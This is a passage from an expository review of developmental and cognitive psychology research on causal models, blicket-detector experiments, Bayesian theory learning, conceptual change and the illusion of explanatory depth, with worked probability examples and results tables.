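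Even with only two features, the causal model doesn't always make a missing cause worse than a missing effect. The share of vesks that have only the substance is P(substance) − P(both), and the share that only glow is P(glow) − P(both). A missing cause is worse exactly when the cause is more common than the effect, as it is in vesks (75% against 65%). If 90% of vesks with the substance glowed and 50% of those without it did, 80% of all vesks would glow. A vesk that glowed without the substance (12.5%) would then be a better example than one that had the substance but didn't glow (7.5%). So if Rehder is right, the causal status effect is a frequent result of reasoning with causal models, and we should expect exceptions.

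In these experiments, unlike the ones with arctic vehicles, the groups differed only in what they believed about causes. The results still don't show that everyday concepts usually contain causal models. Rehder's students had to pass a test on the causal links with no errors before they classified anything, so the links were fresh in their minds. People may not think about causes when they recognize a robin on the lawn.

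### The blicket detector

To test whether preschool children reason with causal models, researchers use a simpler task, because children that young can't give 16 ratings, each out of 100. The task uses the blicket detector, which Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced in 2000 and which was the model for Legare's light boxes. The experimenter tells the child that blickets make the machine light up and play music, and the child has to work out which blocks are blickets. Children can't answer from memory because nobody has seen a blicket before.

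In 2004, Sobel, Joshua Tenenbaum and Gopnik showed three- and four-year-olds two blocks, A and B, that set off the machine together. Then A set it off alone. The children said that A was a blicket, and often that B was not. Another pair, C and D, also set off the machine together, but C did nothing alone. The children said that D was the blicket. B and D had been on the machine equally often and with the same results, yet the children judged them differently because of what they had learned about the other block in each pair.

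Psychologists call the inference about B backward blocking. The success of A "blocks" B from getting credit for the music, and the blocking is backward because the evidence about A comes after B is removed. This inference is a problem for the simplest theories of learning by association, such as the influential one Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. In their theory, the link between a block and the music can change only when the block is present, so seeing A alone should not change B's link to the music.

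According to Bayes' rule, how strongly a child should believe that B is a blicket depends on how common blickets are. In *Bayes and blickets*, Griffiths, Sobel and colleagues assume that the child knows three things about the machine: blocks make it go and not the other way round, whether one block is a blicket has no bearing on whether another is, and the machine goes off if and only if at least one blicket is on it.

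Suppose only one block in six is a blicket. Out of 36 pairs of blocks, A and B, we would expect 25 with no blickets, 5 in which only A is a blicket, 5 in which only B is, and 1 in which both are. When A and B set off the machine together, the child can rule out the first 25 pairs. B is a blicket in 6 of the remaining 11. When A then sets it off alone, the child can also rule out the 5 pairs in which only B is a blicket. That leaves 6 pairs, and B is a blicket in one of them.

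If five blocks in six are blickets, then out of 36 pairs, 1 has no blickets, 5 have only A as a blicket, 5 have only B, and 25 have both. When the two blocks set off the machine together, the pair with no blickets is ruled out, and B is a blicket in 30 of the remaining 35. When A then sets off the machine by itself, the 5 pairs in which only B is a blicket are ruled out too, and B is a blicket in 25 of the remaining 30.

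| Probability that B is a blicket | Blickets are rare | Blickets are common |
|---|---|---|
| Before the blocks touch the machine | 17% | 83% |
| After A and B set it off together | 55% | 86% |
| After A sets it off alone | 17% | 83% |

Sobel and his colleagues tested this with other children, who first saw either 2 or 10 of 12 identical blocks set off the machine. They then saw A and B set it off together, and A set it off alone. Nearly all the children said A was a blicket. According to Sobel (2011), four-year-olds said B was a blicket about 80% of the time when blickets were common and 20% when they were rare. Three-year-olds said so about 80% of the time in both cases.

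The four-year-olds' answers match the model very well, but they are weaker evidence than they look. As the table shows, B's probability ends where it began, so a child who ignored A and B and remembered only whether most of the blocks had worked would give the same answers. To show that someone is following the whole calculation, we need to know what they think partway through, when the chance of a rare blicket should jump to 55%.

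Griffiths and colleagues measured this in adults. They told 60 students that some golf pencils contained "super lead" and that a scanner, really a disguised coffee maker, could detect it. The students tested pencils from a cup, and between 2 and 10 of the 12 they saw contained super lead, depending on the group. They then rated two new pencils before a scan, after both pencils had set off the scanner together, and after one had set it off alone. The model's predictions, made without fitting any numbers to the data, had a correlation of 0.97 with the 30 average ratings. A well-known rival that estimates only the strength of each cause had a correlation of 0.33. The comparison is a little unfair because the rival wasn't designed to account for how common a cause is, but the model's own fit is impressive. Carroll, Cheng and Lu (2013) also found that adults' judgments fit models that spread belief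 over several explanations better than they fit associative ones.

### Do children really reason backward?

The comparison between B and D has a flaw. When C fails, the probability that D is a blicket rises to 100%, so children could say "yes" to D more often than to B without having decided that B was less likely to be one. A better comparison for B is a block that went on the machine with a partner the child learned nothing more about. McCormack, Butterfill and colleagues used a stricter control of this kind. Five- and six-year-olds, but not four-year-olds, thought B was less likely to be a blicket than the comparison block was.

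Three-year-olds may fail because they lack the knowledge the calculation requires. If a child doesn't think that blickets reliably set off the machine, she can infer much less from the evidence. Sobel and Munro (2006), in *When Mr. Blicket Wants It, Children are Bayesian*, made the machine a character who wanted certain objects, and three-year-olds' answers came closer to the Bayesian ones. Children of this age know a good deal about wanting things and much less about machines, so this explanation makes sense. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because a researcher can blame any wrong answer on missing knowledge unless she measures that knowledge separately.

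Older children have trouble with more blocks. Each added block doubles the number of possibilities, from 4 with two blocks to 16 with four, whereas a child who learns by association only has to keep track of one more link. In *Don’t throw the associative baby out with the Bayesian bathwater*, Benton, Kamper and colleagues showed five- and six-year-olds three blocks that set off a machine together, then tested one block alone. The children changed their minds about the other two. In a more demanding experiment, they saw two blocks tested separately and did not reconsider the rest. A simple associative model fitted their answers in both experiments better than a simple Bayesian one.

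Benton and colleagues suggest that children can reason in both ways and use the easier one when a task becomes hard. If so, the Bayesian model describes what children can do with small problems. Most things a child has to explain in everyday life have more than two possible causes, though children usually know enough to ignore most of them.

### Using a causal map to act

According to Gopnik and her colleagues, the hallmark of a causal map is that it lets someone think of an action they have never tried or seen. Learning by trial and error is not enough to show that someone has such a map. In *Causality*, Gopnik describes experiments in which three-month-old babies lay under a mobile connected by a ribbon to one foot and soon learned to kick to make it move. But a baby can do this by repeating whatever worked, much as a rat presses a lever, without knowing anything about what connects the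 foot to the mobile.

In a 2001 study by Gopnik, Sobel and others, preschoolers saw that one block set off the blicket detector and another did not. With both blocks on the machine and the music playing, the experimenter asked them to make it stop. The children tended to take off only the block that had started it. They had to work out for themselves how to stop the machine, a small example of a new intervention. A sceptic could say that they simply removed the block they associated with the music.

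It is harder to explain in this way how children learn which of two things causes the other. Gopnik and colleagues showed preschoolers two puppets that moved together and told them that one made the other go. The experimenter then moved one puppet by hand while the other stayed still. Most of the children concluded that the puppet that had stayed still normally made the other move. They seem to have understood that the hand had taken over from the usual cause, just as paint takes over from the substance in a vesk's blood.

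In a 2007 study, Laura Schulz, Gopnik and Clark Glymour used a toy with two gears and a switch. When the switch was on, both gears turned. Gear B stopped when the experimenter removed gear A, but gear A kept turning when she removed gear B. Preschoolers could infer from this that A was driving B. Wente et al. (2017) point out that children can distinguish a chain like this one from a common cause, in which the switch would turn each gear separately. The difference matters when someone wants to intervene, because removing gear A stops gear B only in the chain.

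Children also connect these powers to what is inside an object. In *The Blicket Within*, four-year-olds expected objects with different internal parts to have different effects, and they expected an effect to move with the part when it was transferred to another object. This connects the blicket detector to essentialism, because a hidden internal cause that someone could in principle remove is much like what Gelman thinks children believe a tiger has.

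An arrow in a causal model doesn't specify how a cause produces its effect, and preschoolers care about that too. Gopnik describes experiments by Thomas Shultz in which one tuning fork's vibrations could travel freely and another's were blocked. Children thought the unblocked fork had made a sound, even when the sound came immediately after someone had used the blocked fork. They relied on what they knew about how sound travels rather than on timing. A defender of causal models can represent this knowledge by giving an arrow from the blocked fork a very low initial probability, but then much of the explanation depends on knowledge about vibrations that is outside the graph.

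### Where people break the rules

Let us add another effect to the vesk. The substance also turns its tongue blue, with the same probabilities as for the glow:

glow ← substance → blue tongue

If we don't know whether a vesk has the substance, its glow helps us predict the color of its tongue. A glowing vesk has a blue tongue 75% of the time, compared with 46% for a vesk that doesn't glow. But if we already know from a blood test that the substance is there, the chance of a blue tongue is 80% whether the vesk glows or not. This is an example of the Markov condition, since the glow was useful only as evidence of the substance.

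People still use this information. Rehder (2025), in *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning*, reports that more than a dozen studies have found such violations. For instance, students learn that low interest rates cause both small trade deficits and high retirement savings. They then judge that a country with low interest rates is more likely to have small trade deficits if its savings are high than if they are normal. They make a similar mistake with causal chains.

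People also have trouble reasoning about effects that have several causes. If a vesk glows and we learn that it has been eating a food that makes vesks glow, we should become less confident that it has the substance, because the food already explains the glow. People usually do become less confident, but not by enough.

These errors are a problem for the claim that folk theories are causal models. The Markov condition lets someone ignore most of a graph and reason about one part at a time. Someone who treats the glow itself as evidence about the tongue may also expect luminous paint to turn tongues blue. Defenders of causal models have offered two main replies.

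### Too few samples?

Davis and Rehder, in *A Process Model of Causal Reasoning*, suggest that people have the right model but take a shortcut when they use it. To judge how likely a blue tongue is, a person imagines one possible vesk, changes one of its features, keeps or rejects the change depending on how probable the new animal is, and repeats the process. The answer depends on how often blue tongues turn up among the imagined animals. Thousands of repetitions would give the correct probabilities, but people stop after a dozen or so. They also start with an animal that obviously fits the theory, with either all of the features or none, so the features seem to go together more often than the model implies.

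This model predicts when the mistake should disappear. In a 2025 experiment, Rehder taught 112 students at New York University about four things linked in a diamond. For example, low interest rates might cause both small trade deficits and high savings, each of which might cause high job mobility. For some students, every cause made its effect more likely, so the states with everything present and everything absent were obvious places to start. For other students, one of the last two links worked the other way, so that high savings, for instance, prevented high job mobility. No state then fitted all four links, so these students should have had no obvious place to start.

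As *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* had predicted, the mistake almost disappeared when one link was negative. When every link was positive, knowing about one of the two middle features changed judgments about the other by an average of 9.6 points out of 100, even though interest rates were already known. With one negative link, the average change was 2.5 points, which could easily be due to chance. People came closest to the correct answer when the theory was hardest to make sense of. Few theories in psychology predict where an error will disappear, so this result is strong evidence for the shortcut.

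### Or a doubtful reasoner?

Marchant, Quillien and Chaigneau (2023), in *Uncertainty can explain apparent mistakes in causal reasoning*, think that much of what looks like a mistake may be sensible. The Markov condition holds for someone who is certain that the causal model is right. People in these experiments have only a stranger's word that interest rates affect savings, and they may suspect that the features are unrelated.

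Someone might know that a vesk has the substance, be 59% sure of what the biologist told them, and think that if the biologist is wrong, glowing and blue tongues each occur by chance half the time. If the vesk glows, the biologist is more likely to be right, so a blue tongue is more likely too. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a blue tongue is 71% if the vesk glows and 61% if it doesn't. A person who reasons without error can therefore show a 10-point gap, about the size of the one Rehder found.

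The figure of 59% best fitted data from an earlier study, in which 43 people each made 27 kinds of judgment about each of three causal structures. Allowing for doubt improved the fit for 40 of them and explained why people's answers were generally too close to 50%. It did not explain why they tended to think that one cause of an effect made another cause more likely. Both the standard model and the one that allows for doubt predict the opposite.

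The amount of doubt also seems too large to be entirely rational. The people in that study had seen 32 examples that matched the causal structure. For a chain with the probabilities they were shown, such examples favour the causal model over pure chance by several thousand to one, so a good Bayesian would have had almost no doubt left. Marchant and colleagues could answer that people doubted whether the model applied to the particular case, much as "wings let birds fly" is true in general but false of ostriches.

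Rehder's diamond is a more serious problem for them. In both versions, interest rates affected deficits and savings in exactly the same way, and only a link further down differed. Someone with the same amount of doubt in both versions should therefore have made the same error in both. To remove the error, the negative link would have had to make people either nearly certain of the theory or nearly certain that it was false. The shortcut explains this result better, though people may well both take shortcuts and have doubts.

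Neither reply abandons causal models, and the evidence doesn't require it. People's judgments depend on which way the causal arrows run and on whether somebody has intervened, which associations alone can't explain. But the models do less well as the theories become more lifelike. In 2026, Rehder, Zheng and colleagues, in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, taught 47 students how four hormones in mice affected one another, then described particular mice and asked what would have happened if a hormone had been absent. A model that left out what had happened to the mouse fitted worst, so most students did use the facts of the case, as they should. Two models that included those facts were the best fit for about 70% of the students. Even these could not predict the full range of answers, although the theory had only four parts.

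## How could a child learn or replace a whole theory?

The causal graph that Rehder's students learned covered only four hormones in mice, whereas a folk theory covers cases its holder has never met. Someone with a theory of illness can reason about a disease she first heard of this morning. She already assumes that something the patient caught, ate or inherited caused the disease, and that the disease causes the symptoms rather than the reverse.

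Gopnik and Wellman call a set of general beliefs like these a framework theory. It specifies what kinds of things exist in a domain and which causal links between them are possible, and more specific theories fit inside it. This greatly reduces the number of causal graphs a learner has to consider. Ten features can form more than four quintillion causal graphs, even if we exclude loops. But if four of the features are actions, two are diseases and four are symptoms, and arrows can run only from actions to diseases and from diseases to symptoms, there are only 16 possible arrows and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible graphs.

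In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) compare a causal model to a circuit diagram, which describes one circuit but isn't the theory of electromagnetism. A graph with a fixed number of parts can represent what Alice thinks Bob wants, but we would need a different graph to add what Bob thinks Carol knows. They suggest that a folk theory is more like a small programming language, with a few special terms, such as "knows" and "wants", that people combine to build a new model for each situation.

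### Learning on two levels at once

Children see only particular events, so they have to infer the general theory from them. A hierarchical Bayesian model describes how they could do this. It has three levels: the data, the particular causal models that might explain the data, and the general theories that make some of those models more likely than others. The probability of a theory after seeing the data is

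P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × Σ P(data | model) × P(model | theory)

The sum covers every particular model, and the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side for each theory by the total for all theories gives probabilities. A theory gains support when the models it makes probable predict what the child saw, even if the child isn't yet sure which of those models is correct.

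Psychologists use Nelson Goodman's term "overhypothesis" for a belief about what kinds of rules are likely. One overhypothesis about a blicket detector is the one-block rule, under which a single blicket sets it off. Another is the two-block rule, under which it needs two blickets at once.

A child sees that blocks A, B and C each do nothing when placed alone on the machine. A and B together also do nothing, as do B and C, but A and C together set it off. Suppose she initially gives the two-block rule a 10% chance, thinks each block is as likely as not to be a blicket, and expects the machine to do the wrong thing on one trial in ten.

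If the two-block rule is true and A and C are the blickets, the probability of getting all six results is 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53, because the machine must respond correctly every time. The best explanation under the one-block rule is that none of the blocks is a blicket and the machine went off once by mistake, which gives the results a probability of 0.9⁵ × 0.1 ≈ 0.06. There are eight possible combinations of blickets and non-blickets among three blocks, and averaging the probability of the results over all eight gives 0.098 for the two-block rule and 0.009 for the one-block rule. The evidence therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the two-block rule by about 11, raising the rule's probability from 10% to 55%. If three new blocks give the same results, it rises to 93%.

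The child has learned the general rule quickly because every set of blocks is evidence about it, while only the trials with block A bear directly on A. But the result depends on what she believed at the start. If she had given the two-block rule a one-in-a-thousand chance, its probability would have reached only 11% after both sets. If she had thought the machine made a mistake only once in 100 trials, a single set would have multiplied the odds of the two-block rule by about 100.

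### Children who beat adults

Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues (2014), in *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, used this evidence to compare children with adults. In their main experiment, they divided 74 children, most of them four or five years old, and 82 students into three groups. One group saw two sets of blocks that followed the two-block rule, another saw two sets that followed the one-block rule, and the third had no training.

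Everyone then saw three new blocks, D, E and F. On its own, D did nothing in three trials, and E did nothing in one. D and F together set off the machine twice, and all three blocks together set it off once. Under the one-block rule, F is a blicket and D isn't. Under the two-block rule, D and F are both blickets, and E may or may not be one.

The table shows how often people who had seen evidence for the two-block rule called each block a blicket, and what the calculation above gives for a learner who starts out more or less open to that rule.

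| | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 92% | 68% | 88% |
| Calculated, if the two-block rule starts at 10% | 95% | 49% | 99% |
| Adults | 25% | 11% | 71% |
| Calculated, if the two-block rule starts at 0.1% | 18% | 17% | over 99% |

The starting figures are only illustrative, and one can easily choose figures that come fairly close. But they show that two people can see the same evidence, follow the same rule of inference and reach opposite conclusions about D.

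Lucas and colleagues fitted a more flexible model, in which the chance that n blickets will set off the machine is

1 / (1 + e^(−g(n − b)))

Here b is the number of blickets that gives the machine an even chance of going off, and g is how sharply the chance rises around that number. The model fitted adults best with a starting average for b of 0.2 and a variance of 0.05, which means they began almost certain that one blicket was enough. It fitted children best with an average of 1.2 and a variance of 1.9, which means they considered a much wider range of rules. Across all the experiments, the model's predictions correlated at 0.93 with people's judgments.

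Part of the difference between children and adults may come from children saying "yes" more often. Without any training, 42% of children called D a blicket, compared with 8% of adults. But evidence for the two-block rule raised the children's figure by 50 points and the adults' by only 17. The children also acted on what they had learned. When the experimenter asked what they would use to turn the machine on, 21 of 25 chose more than one block after seeing evidence for the two-block rule, and none of 25 did after evidence for the one-block rule. Only 10 of 28 adults chose more than one block.

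Adults might have special expectations about machines, so Lucas and colleagues repeated the test with 27 other students, using flowers that made a toy bear sneeze. None of these students thought the flower in D's position was a cause. The adults may still have paid less attention than the children, because they took part in groups and wrote down their answers, while each child sat alone with an experimenter. Adults who had one-block training gave almost the same answers as adults with no training, so those answers don't show whether they were following closely.

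### Other ages and other places

Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues (2017), in *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history*, tested the ages between four and adulthood. After seeing evidence for the two-block rule, 56% of six- and seven-year-olds, 60% of nine- to eleven-year-olds and 28% of twelve- to fourteen-year-olds called D a blicket. The figures for four-year-olds and adults come from Lucas and colleagues, so they aren't an independent replication.

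The pattern was different when people explained behaviour. Participants saw dolls play, or refuse to play, on toys that looked risky, and then explained why. With no evidence either way, adolescents mostly mentioned the doll's personality. When the evidence pointed to the situation, they mentioned the situation more often than six-year-olds or adults did. Adolescents therefore had a strong prior belief but gave it up more readily than adults did. This is hard to explain if people become less flexible only because they know more.

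Wente, Kimura and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Learning Across Culture and Socioeconomic Status*, ran the block experiment with 90 four- and five-year-olds from lower-income families in Lima and 145 Peruvian students. After two-block evidence, 87% of the children and 10% of the adults called D a blicket, which replicates the difference between children and adults. But the children were less sceptical to begin with, since 60% of those without training also called D a blicket.

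Training blocks A and C had set off the machine together, yet the Peruvian adults called A a blicket only 29% of the time and C only 20%. We would expect these answers from people who kept the one-block rule and put the single success down to a fault. They may also have been reluctant to use the name for a block that did nothing alone. Their choices of what to put on the machine could have helped settle this, but the question was hard to translate into Spanish without hinting at one block or several, and Wente and colleagues left those answers out of their analysis.

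They also tested 96 children in Head Start, a programme for low-income families in the United States, and report that these children too learned both kinds of rule but differed in some ways from better-off American children. In the one-block training, for example, a block that never worked alone was easy to identify, but Head Start children called it a blicket about half the time, compared with 15% for the better-off group. The Head Start children seem to have had difficulty following the trials or the question, which would affect their answers whatever they believed about causes.

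### Can worry cause a stomach ache?

Children in these experiments had no long-held beliefs about blickets to give up. Schulz, Bonawitz and Griffiths (2007), in *Can Being Scared Cause Tummy Aches?*, instead studied a belief that preschoolers already have. Children of this age usually deny that a feeling can cause an involuntary change in the body, for example that embarrassment can make someone blush.

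The children heard a story about Bunny, who is scared of show-and-tell. Every morning for a week she feels scared, eats a different food and gets a tummy ache. In the afternoons she eats other things and feels fine. The experimenter then asked whether Sunday's tummy ache came from feeling scared or from eating a sandwich. A second story has the same pattern, but all the possible causes are physical. In it, Bambi runs through cattails and one other place every morning and gets itchy spots.

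All 16 four- and five-year-olds who heard Bambi's whole story blamed the cattails. Eight of the 16 blamed fear for Bunny's tummy ache, compared with 2 of 16 who had heard only the last page. Children of about three and a half learned just as well from Bambi's story, but Bunny's had no effect on them. The youngest children didn't learn from either story.

Schulz and colleagues modelled the children's theory as starting probabilities of 40% that any given food causes a tummy ache and 10% that fear does. If fear isn't a cause, all seven morning foods must be, and the probability of that combination is 0.9 × 0.4⁷ ≈ 0.0015. The odds that fear is a cause are therefore 0.1 to 0.0015, or about 68 to 1. The sandwich might also be a cause. If a child splits the blame between fear and the sandwich when both are causes, she should blame fear about 79% of the time.

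The model's predictions correlated at 0.85 with the older children's answers overall, but only half of these children blamed fear. By the same calculation, to end up at 50%, a child would have to start by giving fear about a 1 in 370 chance. Either children resist the idea much more strongly than the model assumes, or they didn't remember all seven mornings.

Half is also what we would expect if the story had just confused them. Schulz and colleagues therefore gave 20 other children a version with three possible causes each morning, and 55% still chose fear, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. These children then heard about a puppy who was worried about school and had a sore stomach. When asked why it hurt, 70% gave a psychological explanation, compared with 30% of children who hadn't heard about Bunny. But children who had blamed Bunny's food were almost as likely to give a psychological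 explanation as those who had blamed her fear (6 of 9 against 8 of 11), so some of them may have given one just because the story had made them think about worries.

The children didn't extend what they learned about stomachs to the rest of the body. In another experiment, only about a third said that worrying could cause a headache or that being nervous could make someone sick, and hearing Bunny's story made no reliable difference. They had accepted one new link between mind and body but kept their general belief that such links don't exist. That is reasonable, since the picture book covered only seven mornings. The study therefore shows children revising a particular causal model, but leaves open how they revise a framework theory.

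### Searching for a theory

Two rules for a machine are easy to compare once they are written down, but a child has to come up with the rules first. *Theory learning as stochastic search in the language of thought* (Ullman, Goodman and Tenenbaum, 2012) describes a theory as a set of logical laws generated by a grammar, roughly as English grammar generates sentences. The learner searches by trying out theories partly at random. In an earlier version, *Theory Acquisition as Stochastic Search* (Ullman, Goodman and Tenenbaum, 2010), the learner must also search for the specific model that best explains the data under each theory she considers.

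Searching for the right law takes a lot of work. If a law has six places to fill and 20 options for each, there are 64 million possible laws, and testing them all at one per second would take about two years. Ullman and colleagues contrast this search with how neural networks learn. A slight change to a network usually makes its errors slightly larger or smaller, so it can improve through many small adjustments. But a change to a logical law may not help until the learner has changed something else.

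Suppose a girl has three magnets, three iron nails and four wooden beads. She believes in one kind of special object, "stickers", and one law, that any two stickers attract each other. If she counts the magnets and nails as stickers, she is right about 42 of the 45 possible pairs and wrong about the three pairs of nails. To get all 45 right, she needs a second kind of special object and a second law, that objects of the new kind attract stickers but not each other.

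Adding the law makes her theory longer and no more accurate. Moving one nail into the new kind doesn't help either, because she is still wrong about three pairs. Moving a second nail reduces the errors to two, and moving the third eliminates them. If she accepted only changes that immediately improved her theory, she would never make the first one.

A learner can escape from such a trap by sometimes accepting a worse theory. In simulated annealing, a method that computer scientists named after the slow cooling of hot metal, the chance of accepting a less probable theory is

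(P(new theory | data) / P(old theory | data))^(1/T)

T is the "temperature". If the new theory is 100 times less probable than the old one, the learner accepts it 1% of the time when T is 1 and 32% of the time when T is 4. Starting with a high temperature lets her try very different theories, and gradually lowering it lets her settle on a good one.

*Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (Gopnik, 2020) suggests that human childhood is the hot part of this process. Children can try unlikely ideas because adults feed and protect them, while adults have to act on what they already know. This might explain why children did better with the two-block rule, and Lucas and colleagues think their results fit both this explanation and the idea that children start with weaker beliefs. With only two rules to choose from, though, raising the temperature pulls their probabilities towards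 50%. It can't make the less likely rule the favourite, yet the children clearly favoured that rule. This limit might not hold with a larger set of possible rules.

### Can children learn what they could not think before?

Bayes' rule can make a theory more or less probable, but a theory that starts with zero probability stays there whatever the evidence. Jerry Fodor built an argument on a similar point in 1975. He said that learning a concept means testing hypotheses about what it applies to, and nobody can test a hypothesis they can't think. He concluded that a child can't learn a basic concept she doesn't already have, and he was willing to accept that an enormous number of concepts are innate.

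Defenders of program search can answer that the child starts with building blocks and a way to combine them, but still has to find the right combinations. The girl with the magnets was able to build her second law from the start, but she had never considered it, so finding it was a real discovery. Fodor could accept all this and still insist that she can't express anything now that she couldn't have expressed before.

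Carey disagrees, and her main example outside mathematics is biology. In her 1985 research she told children that people or dogs have an unfamiliar organ, then asked what else has one. Four-year-olds were more willing to say that other animals have the organ when they were told about people than when they were told about dogs. They seemed to understand animals by comparing them with people. Children of this age also often say that plants aren't alive, or that the sun is, and they may think of death as a kind of sleep or a move to another place.

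By about ten, according to Carey, children have merged animals and plants into a new concept, "living thing". They now understand death as the point at which the body stops working. If "alive" used to mean something like "active" or "real", they couldn't have defined the new concept by combining the old ones. (The old ideas may survive beside the new.)

There is good evidence that some of these beliefs change together. In 2003 Virginia Slaughter and Michelle Lyons taught preschoolers how the organs of the body keep a person alive, and the children's understanding of death improved too. Carey's account of where children start is less certain. Patricia Herrmann, Sandra Waxman and Douglas Medin reported in 2010 that urban five-year-olds reason about animals by comparing them with people, but three-year-olds don't. Five-year-olds may have picked up the habit from stories in which animals talk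 and wear clothes.

Carey calls the process that creates new concepts bootstrapping, and her best example is number. Many two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four, five" without knowing what most of the words mean. Over the next year or more they learn what "one" means, then "two", then "three". Eventually they notice that each next word in the list means one more object, and from this they can work out the later words. The list gave them symbols in a fixed order before they had the matching concepts. In biology, words such as "alive", "grow" and "die" could play a similar part.

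Lance Rips and his colleagues objected that the crucial step assumes what it is meant to explain. A child who has counted only to ten could just as well conclude that the numbers then start again from one, as the hours on a clock do after twelve. To rule this out, she seems to need the idea that every number has a new successor, which is most of what she is supposed to learn. Carey answers that a symbol can get part of its meaning from its place among other symbols, so the child can use it before she can explain it in terms she already understands.

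In 2012 Steven Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman wrote a program that learned number words much as children do, first one at a time and then all at once. It started with operations for comparing small sets, moving to the next word and applying a rule to its own output. The program makes bootstrapping far less mysterious, but it also supports Fodor, since it could have expressed its final concept from the start. The disagreement is then about whether young children have those operations, which studies of learning alone can't easily settle. Gopnik and Wellman think that even newborns may have theories, while Carey thinks infants have simpler systems of knowledge that become theories only later, with the help of language and analogy.

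Carey's work complicates the idea that children learn well because they have so little self-control. In 2014, Deborah Zaitchik, Yeshim Iqbal and Carey found that five- to seven-year-olds who were better at controlling their attention and impulses had a more advanced understanding of life and death, after allowing for age and vocabulary. The two findings may be about different kinds of learning. Adults could easily state the two-block rule but thought it unlikely, so children only had to take it seriously. A child working out what "alive" means has to hold on to a half-understood idea for years and keep ignoring the obvious answer that the sun is alive because it moves.

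## How can folk theories work if people know so little?

A child who has worked out what "alive" means still knows very little about how a body works, and many adults know little more. This is awkward for the theory account, which relies on people's causal beliefs. Even Keil, one of the account's founders, calls intuitive theories "a mess" in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010).

When researchers ask people how a cylinder lock, a flush toilet or a bicycle works, some can name only one or two of the right parts. Other beliefs don't fit together. A child may think that the body turns food into energy, and also that food stays more or less whole in various spaces inside it. Another child may insist that all birds fly, that penguins are birds, and that penguins can't fly. (This could be less of a contradiction than it looks, if the child means "all birds fly" in the loose way that adults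 mean "birds lay eggs".)

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also tend to think they know more than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Keil named one form of this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge, and rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Then they rated their understanding again.

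Their ratings fell, and other researchers later calculated from two of the studies that the effect was 0.49 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a fall of that size moves an average person to about the 31st percentile of the original ratings. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta, so the illusion is more than a general tendency to boast.

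In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at why the ratings fall. In three experiments, people rated their understanding of six things from 1 to 7, tried to explain one of them, and then rated all six again. In the second and third experiments, a control group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of giving an explanation. The table shows how many points the average rating fell.

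| Experiment | The thing they explained | The five things they did not explain | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.39 | 0.54 | |
| Second | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Third | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

The illusion replicated, but the results cast doubt on the usual account, in which people who try to explain a zipper discover the gaps in what they know about zippers. People's ratings of their own understanding fell at least as much for things they hadn't been asked to explain. The third experiment included snow, earthquakes and trade with China as well as devices, and people still became less confident about things unrelated to the one they had explained. Ratings also fell somewhat among people who had only copied out a text. So a lower second rating is weak evidence of how much a person knows about zippers in particular. Ratings for the explained item fell by only 0.11 to 0.20 standard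 deviations, much less than in the original studies, though these participants explained only one thing and didn't read an expert's explanation.

Researchers also haven't settled why people overrate their understanding. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that they confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know which button to press, not to hear about radio waves. Keil similarly proposes that people have a rough sense of what kind of causes are involved and mistake it for detailed knowledge. Gaviria and Corredor point out that this can't be the whole explanation, because graduates overestimate their ability to explain topics in their own field but not everyday topics such as WiFi.

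For the theory account, however, ignorance is a bigger problem than overconfidence, because people's confidence in a theory need not match how good it is. In *The science of cycology*, Lawson directly tested what people know about bicycles and found frequent, serious mistakes, such as the belief that the chain goes around both wheels, which would make a bicycle hard to steer. Bicycle experts and people who had a real bicycle in front of them made fewer mistakes, but still made some.

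Lawson considers these results inconsistent with strong versions of the theory account, and that seems right. People who put the chain on the wrong wheel can presumably still tell a bicycle from a scooter, so their concept "bicycle" can't depend on a correct account of how the chain drives it. But they presumably also know that pedalling makes the bicycle go and turning the handlebars steers it. A weaker theory account could require only beliefs like these.

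### Knowing what matters and whom to ask

Keil defends roughly that weaker account. He argues that people understand mechanisms poorly but are good at sensing which kinds of causes matter in a domain, and that this sense helps them find someone who knows the rest. Wilson and Keil had observed long before, in *The Shadows and Shallows of Explanation*, that people explain things constantly but seldom in much depth.

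His first argument is that scientists also have gaps in their understanding, so if gaps ruled out having a theory, few scientists would have one. Most cognitive scientists who use brain scanners have only a modest technical grasp of how the signals become results. A biologist who studies how cells move relies on an expert in fluorescence microscopy, who in turn relies on experts in optics and fluorescent chemistry. Heck (2026) goes further in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, arguing that scientific explanations are always incomplete.

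People need some knowledge to rely on experts. Suppose a dozen people catch a new strain of flu, and all happen to be wearing striped shirts. Nobody would look for an expert on people who wear striped shirts. But if they all had diabetes, it would make sense to call a diabetes specialist, and a person can see this without any idea of how diabetes might affect flu.

Keil wanted to know when children begin to make such judgments. In a preliminary study, 25 adults and 77 children in kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade rated how much each of 12 topics needed an expert. Half of the topics had many causes to learn about, such as dogs that are good at hunting, hybrid cars, and the clouds in thunderstorms. The others had almost none, such as dogs with red collars, cars with more bugs on the right side of the windshield than on the left, and clouds shaped like teddy bears. Fourth graders answered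 almost like adults. Kindergartners saw the difference only for artifacts, and children began to see it for living things and other natural things at about second grade.

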